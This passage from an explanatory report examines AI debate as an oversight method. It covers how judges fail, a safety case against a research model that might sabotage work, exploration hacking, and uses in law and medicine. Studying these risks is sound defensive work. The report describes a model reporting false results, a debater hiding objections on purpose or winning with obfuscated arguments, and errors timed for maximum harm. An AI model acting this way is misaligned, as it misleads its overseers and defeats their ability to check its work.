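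Two tasks can produce different failures even when both have checkable answers. In 89 to 100% of the reviewed cases where judges accepted wrong answers to grid puzzles, they trusted the proposer's rule. On programming problems, the two weakest judges skipped the work in 92 to 100% of such cases. A designer who had audited only programming might tell the judge to do more checking, which wouldn't help a judge that already checks diligently against the wrong rule. Different models did the two tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

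It is safer to use several dissimilar proxies and adopt debate only if it helps on all of them. If it helps on only some, the designer has little reason to expect it to help on the real task. Planting errors in good answers is a useful extra test, but it covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

### What a safety case would require

Passing the audit means that debate made the judge more accurate on a set of cases, but not that a model trained on the judge's verdicts is safe. To argue that the model is safe, a developer would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

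Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside a company. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The safety case makes four main claims:

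1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during deployment because debate training continues.
4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The audit mostly bears on the second claim, which depends partly on the quality of the judge. Random errors should average out over training, so the concern is systematic errors. The second claim also needs a proof that dishonest debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues identify another gap, which is that a debater can use the same term in different senses in different parts of an argument. A judge who sees only the last disputed step would miss the switch.

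The first claim faces a problem called exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. A critic might, for example, conceal a good objection by never raising it. An audit can't detect this because it measures what the critic does, not what it could do. One possible test is to hold one debater fixed and keep training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues suggest this and several other tests, but say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

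The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions serious harm would take. Suppose sabotage takes at least five, and the model takes 1,000 actions before each reset. If errors are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.4% when 0.1% of actions are bad and about 97% when 1% are. A model trying to cause harm would not make independent errors, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as damaging as it can be. Regular resets are meant to stop errors from accumulating across tasks.

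The argument doesn't cover settings where one mistake could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues conclude that, with current techniques, it isn't strong even in the setting it does cover.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment researchers mostly use safety cases to justify systems that developers have already built, whereas established safety-critical industries use them to think about hazards throughout a system's life. Keeping the results of every audit from the start of training would supply some of the missing history, but only for the debaters and the judge.

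### Law, medicine and autonomous systems

*AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* warns of possible errors in several fields where some rules take priority over others when they conflict. A legal model might focus on which authority ranks highest and miss a rule that plainly applies. A medical model might keep requesting tests when the patient needs treatment. An autonomous vehicle might fail to act because no sensor confirms that a pedestrian is about to cross, even though the person's posture makes it obvious.

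These warnings are speculative extrapolations from the board-game puzzles, but designers can use them as a list of mistakes to look for when reading verdicts.

In law, lawyers could write the audit cases and include some where an exception outranks the general rule but one of the exception's conditions isn't met. Lawyers will disagree about other cases, particularly those that require balancing one principle against another. These cases have no single correct label, so the designer should report results on them separately.

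If a medical record doesn't mention a penicillin allergy, the patient may not have one, or nobody may have asked. This matters because an allergy would override the usual choice of antibiotic. The judge's instructions have to specify how to interpret a missing entry, and often the right verdict will be to ask the patient. "Unknown" is therefore a legitimate answer in medicine, but it can delay treatment, so the audit should count unnecessary delays separately from wrong diagnoses.

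Debate is usually too slow to control autonomous systems directly. Elasky and colleagues estimate that the fastest verdicts after a single critique in their experiments took nearly two minutes, while a self-driving car may have less than a second to decide. Debate could instead help engineers find conflicts in the driving rules beforehand or review recorded decisions afterwards.

### What laboratories have disclosed

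*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. That is one paper's assessment, and laboratories may use methods they haven't published. The paper also doesn't establish whether any laboratory uses something simpler, such as a single critic that reviews another model's answers.

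Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the results of their debate training experiments as an encouraging early step. They say the most important open question is whether the benefits extend to tasks without checkable answers.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey from September 2026, calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical and says it is too early to rank oversight methods for AI agents in production. "Primarily theoretical" understates the recent experimental evidence, but those experiments used mathematics, code and puzzles, not the work of deployed agents. A laboratory that uses debate could help outsiders assess it by publishing the judge's error rates with and without a critic, the tasks it measured them on, and how often it repeats the test.
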